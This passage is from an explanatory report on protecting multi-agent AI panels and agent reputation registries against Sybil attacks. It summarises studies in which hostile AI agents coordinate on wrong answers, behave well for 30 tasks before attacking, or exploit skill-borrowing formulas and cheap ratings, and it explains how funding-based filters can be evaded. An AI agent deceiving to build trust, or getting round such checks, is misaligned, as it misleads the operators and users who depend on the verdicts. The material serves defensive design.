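*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with ten agents, three of them hostile. The system combines each agent's record with checks on its current answer, including a small model's estimate of whether it is correct. It then selects seven agents and weights their answers. The attacks included coordinating on wrong answers, making small changes to honest answers, and behaving well for 30 tasks before attacking. Each of the three datasets had 100 tasks and 112 combinations of attack, models and hostile agents.

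The table gives average scores in percent. Zhang and colleagues picked the best other method separately for each comparison, so it isn't always the same.

| Test | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Programming | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| Labelling emotions, exact match | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
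| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

On maths, MiniRep led by 7.5 points without an attack and 7.6 points under attack, so it seems better at combining maths answers in general but shows little sign of extra resistance to attackers. Its programming score was slightly higher under attack than without one, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise. Against agents that built up a reputation before attacking on programming tasks, MiniRep tied with the best alternative in two of eight conditions and beat it in five, but only by one to three points (one to three tasks out of 100).

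MiniRep also limits the influence of copies. If m agents run the same model and the largest individual weight among them is p, their combined weight can't exceed

p × (1 + 0.15 × (√m − 1)).

Three equal copies count as 1.11 agents and a hundred count as 2.35. This limit works well as long as the panel knows which agents are copies, and Zhang and colleagues assume it does. An attacker who declared a different model for every identity would avoid the limit.

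The detector's flagging limit also matches the test too closely. It can flag at most 30% of agents for suspicious answers, exactly the share of hostile agents in the experiment. If ten of 20 agents were Sybils, at least four would escape the flag. A designer who uses such a detector should test it with more attackers than it can flag.

### When attackers can bring new identities

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied a system that sends each task to one agent, using a separate trust score for each skill. They let attackers join, return under a new name and split into as many as six identities. They used public logs of 14 agents doing 168 tasks with everyday apps. The best single agent had an average score of 0.743. Choosing the best agent for each skill raised the average to 0.784, but on a harder set of tasks the gain was only 0.01.

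Agents often have short records on a particular skill, so the system also borrows evidence from related skills. Suppose an agent has n results on phone tasks with an average score of s, and N results on note-taking tasks with an average of S. Its estimated score on phone tasks is

(n × s + β × N × S) / (n + β × N),

where β is the weight of the borrowed evidence. Xia and Wang set β to 0.1.

An attacker with no phone results has n = 0, so β and N cancel and the estimate equals S. One success at note-taking therefore gives it a perfect estimated score on phone tasks. In the test, this sent phone tasks to an agent that couldn't do them. The loss, measured as the shortfall in ability from the best available agent, rose from 0 to 0.94. Limiting the attacker's note-taking results or lowering β made no difference, because neither changes the estimate.

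Only one defence brought the loss back to zero, which was to stop borrowing for agents with no direct results on the skill. An attacker could get round this by deliberately failing one phone task, but it then needed 64 note-taking successes to reach a high enough estimate (6.4/7.4, or 0.86). After two failures, 64 successes weren't enough. But by the same formula, an attacker that solved one easy phone task and failed none would have a perfect estimate of 1.

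Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as in the reputation score from the first section, would also stop β and N from cancelling. One note-taking success would then give an estimate of 1.1/2.1, or 0.52. Xia and Wang didn't test this and don't claim that their system resists Sybil attacks.

One fake identity is enough to capture a system that picks a single agent, so this experiment doesn't show how many it would take to outvote a panel. Agent Bazaar, the simulated car market described earlier, also allowed identities to be replaced, but its buyers made their own decisions, so it didn't test a panel either. A designer still has to test the actual panel against floods of different sizes.

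### Auditing an open registry of agents

Once a system is running, nobody can tell the auditor which identities are Sybils. An audit can still produce findings, as it did for ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains. The first part of the standard lets anyone register an agent, and the second lets other accounts leave feedback on it. The third, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running on the chains studied.

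Xiong, Li and colleagues collected all registrations and feedback on three blockchains from the launch in January and February 2026 to 13 May, and found 173,473 registered agents (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026).

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
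| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged through shared funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues counted the services that agents declared in their files and called them live, so the share of agents with a working service may be even lower. The descriptions of 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, used the same text template. On Ethereum, the top 1% of accounts owned 58.5% of the agents.

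However, concentrated registration doesn't prove an attack. The platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different accounts. An auditor who looked only at who registered the agents would have mistaken Nookplot for an attacker.

### How few ratings change a score

The registry's built-in summary averages the ratings a caller selects. Because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating, one extreme rating can move the average to almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

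Limiting ratings to a fixed scale stops this trick, but attackers can still add top ratings. To lift an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a threshold τ, an attacker needs

k = n × (τ − m) / (v − τ)

ratings at the maximum v, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 75 needs 15 ratings of 100 to reach 90. That costs about 4 cents on Base and 83 cents on Ethereum.

Most agents have fewer ratings, so the median agent needed just one, and 68% to 88% needed five or fewer. On Base, the median cost was $0.0027. The median agent with identifiable payments had received $0.70, about 259 times as much.

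Using the median instead of the mean would help popular agents, since an attacker would need to control about half of their ratings. It would do little for an agent with four ratings, because an attacker could control the median by adding five hostile ratings for about 1.4 cents on Base.

The contract stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Reviewers also don't have to show that they have used the agent. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each chain came without a payment record or a link to a task. Reviewers can add a payment record, but the contract doesn't check it. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the feedback with such a record and the same share of the feedback with no evidence, so the unchecked record was useless as a filter.

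### What shared funding can get wrong

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing each reviewer to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They could do this because a new account on these blockchains usually needs a little currency for transaction fees, and somebody has to send it. They treated reviewers with a common source as a possible coordinated group, even across blockchains.

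This is a sensible way to find accounts to investigate, but it can link strangers. Customers who withdraw money from the same exchange may share a first funder, and so may employees whose company pays their fees. Xiong and colleagues excluded funding by smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) but do not describe excluding exchanges. They also report no error rate for the method. *AgentValve* describes the flagged reviewers as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns".

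Excluding exchanges from the filter would let an attacker escape it by funding every account from one exchange. Excluding smart contracts already leaves a similar gap. One operator on Base used a contract to fund 80 reviewer accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards. The researchers found this group by tracing the funding transactions back to the person or program that started them.

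Reviewers' behaviour provides a second kind of evidence. For each group, Xiong and colleagues compared the number of agents rated with the number of ratings, and counted how often a reviewer rated the same agent again. Nine linked reviewers on Ethereum gave 90 ratings to three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers produced 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the feedback on that chain.

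Even this pattern doesn't reveal a motive. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points among agents that also had other feedback. On Base, they covered agents of every quality, including thousands with no registration file. Some of these groups could be automated rating services that use many accounts. The flagged feedback on Ethereum looked more like deliberate promotion, since removing it lowered the scores of agents with a declared service by a median of 15.9 points.

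### When there is nothing left to rebuild from

Removing the flagged feedback left 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base with no ratings, so their scores could not be corrected. An honest agent whose only ratings came from a flagged group would look the same as one that had bought its reputation.

An operator should avoid punishing agents just for receiving flagged feedback. Otherwise an attacker could get a competitor removed by spending a few cents to praise it from obviously linked accounts.

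A panel can recover from a Sybil attack more easily if its judges earn credit for correct verdicts on checked answers. Each judge's record then depends only on that judge's own work, so deleting the Sybils leaves the other records intact. If judges earned credit by agreeing with the panel, the operator would have to recalculate every past panel verdict without the Sybils, then every score based on those verdicts.

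A simple Kelly market is also easy to repair. The market price is the same for every trader, so Sybils don't affect the ratio between two honest traders' wealth. The operator can delete the Sybils and scale up the remaining holdings, provided the honest traders would have made the same forecasts without the Sybils.

### Changes to the registry

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes:

- Distinguish reserved identities from working agents, and hide inactive ones from searches.
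- Define the unit, range and direction of each type of rating, so that a score out of 5 never enters the same average as one out of 100.
- Use a median or trimmed mean, and limit each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Require proof of a real payment or task, or at least show how much of the feedback has it.
- Make influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, for example through deposits or weights based on settled payments.
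- Provide a standard Sybil filter that groups reviewers by funding or verified identity, caps each group's influence and bars an owner's group from rating the owner's agents.

The recommendation on payments looks the most useful because it makes attackers spend money rather than just hide its source. It still requires checks against payments between an attacker's own accounts. The researchers haven't built or tested any of the six changes.

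They reported their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper after receiving the team's comments. The standard had already warned that unfiltered averages were vulnerable to Sybils and left the filtering to outside services. Two later designs address this weakness. Ramji and colleagues calculate ratings from settled payments, and *AgentValve* limits how much money is at risk, but neither repairs the feedback already in the registry.

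### Warning signs and responses

None of these signs proves an attack, so the first response should be one the operator can undo, such as freezing an identity's weight while someone investigates.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict changes when the operator recounts it without newcomers | A group of good new judges has joined | Hold the verdict for human review and check the newcomers on known answers |
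| Registrations rise suddenly | A platform is registering its customers | Raise the entry price temporarily and ask the platform who controls each identity |
| Several judges share a funder, owner or payment account | They use the same exchange or employer | Cap their combined weight until they show that they are separate |
| Many identities give the same scores in the same order, then stop | An automated service has finished a job | Freeze their weight and trace who started and paid for them |
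| One judge keeps rating the same agent | The judge is a regular customer | Limit how much repeated ratings from one judge can count |
| A judge does much better on prepared checks than on questions checked afterwards | The prepared checks are easier | Replace the checks and recalculate the judge's weight from the later ones |
| A judge with a record on easy questions decides a valuable verdict | The judge has taken on a new kind of work | Require a record on similar questions and check the verdict independently |
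| A new identity resembles one that recently lost its credit | Both run the same model | Compare owners and unusual errors, and lower the starting credit if restarting pays |
| Judges agree more often while accuracy on outside checks falls | The questions have become misleading | Stop rewarding agreement and look for shared models, sources and owners |
| Accurate newcomers leave before gaining any weight | They have found better-paid work | Review the entry price, starting credit and number of checks |
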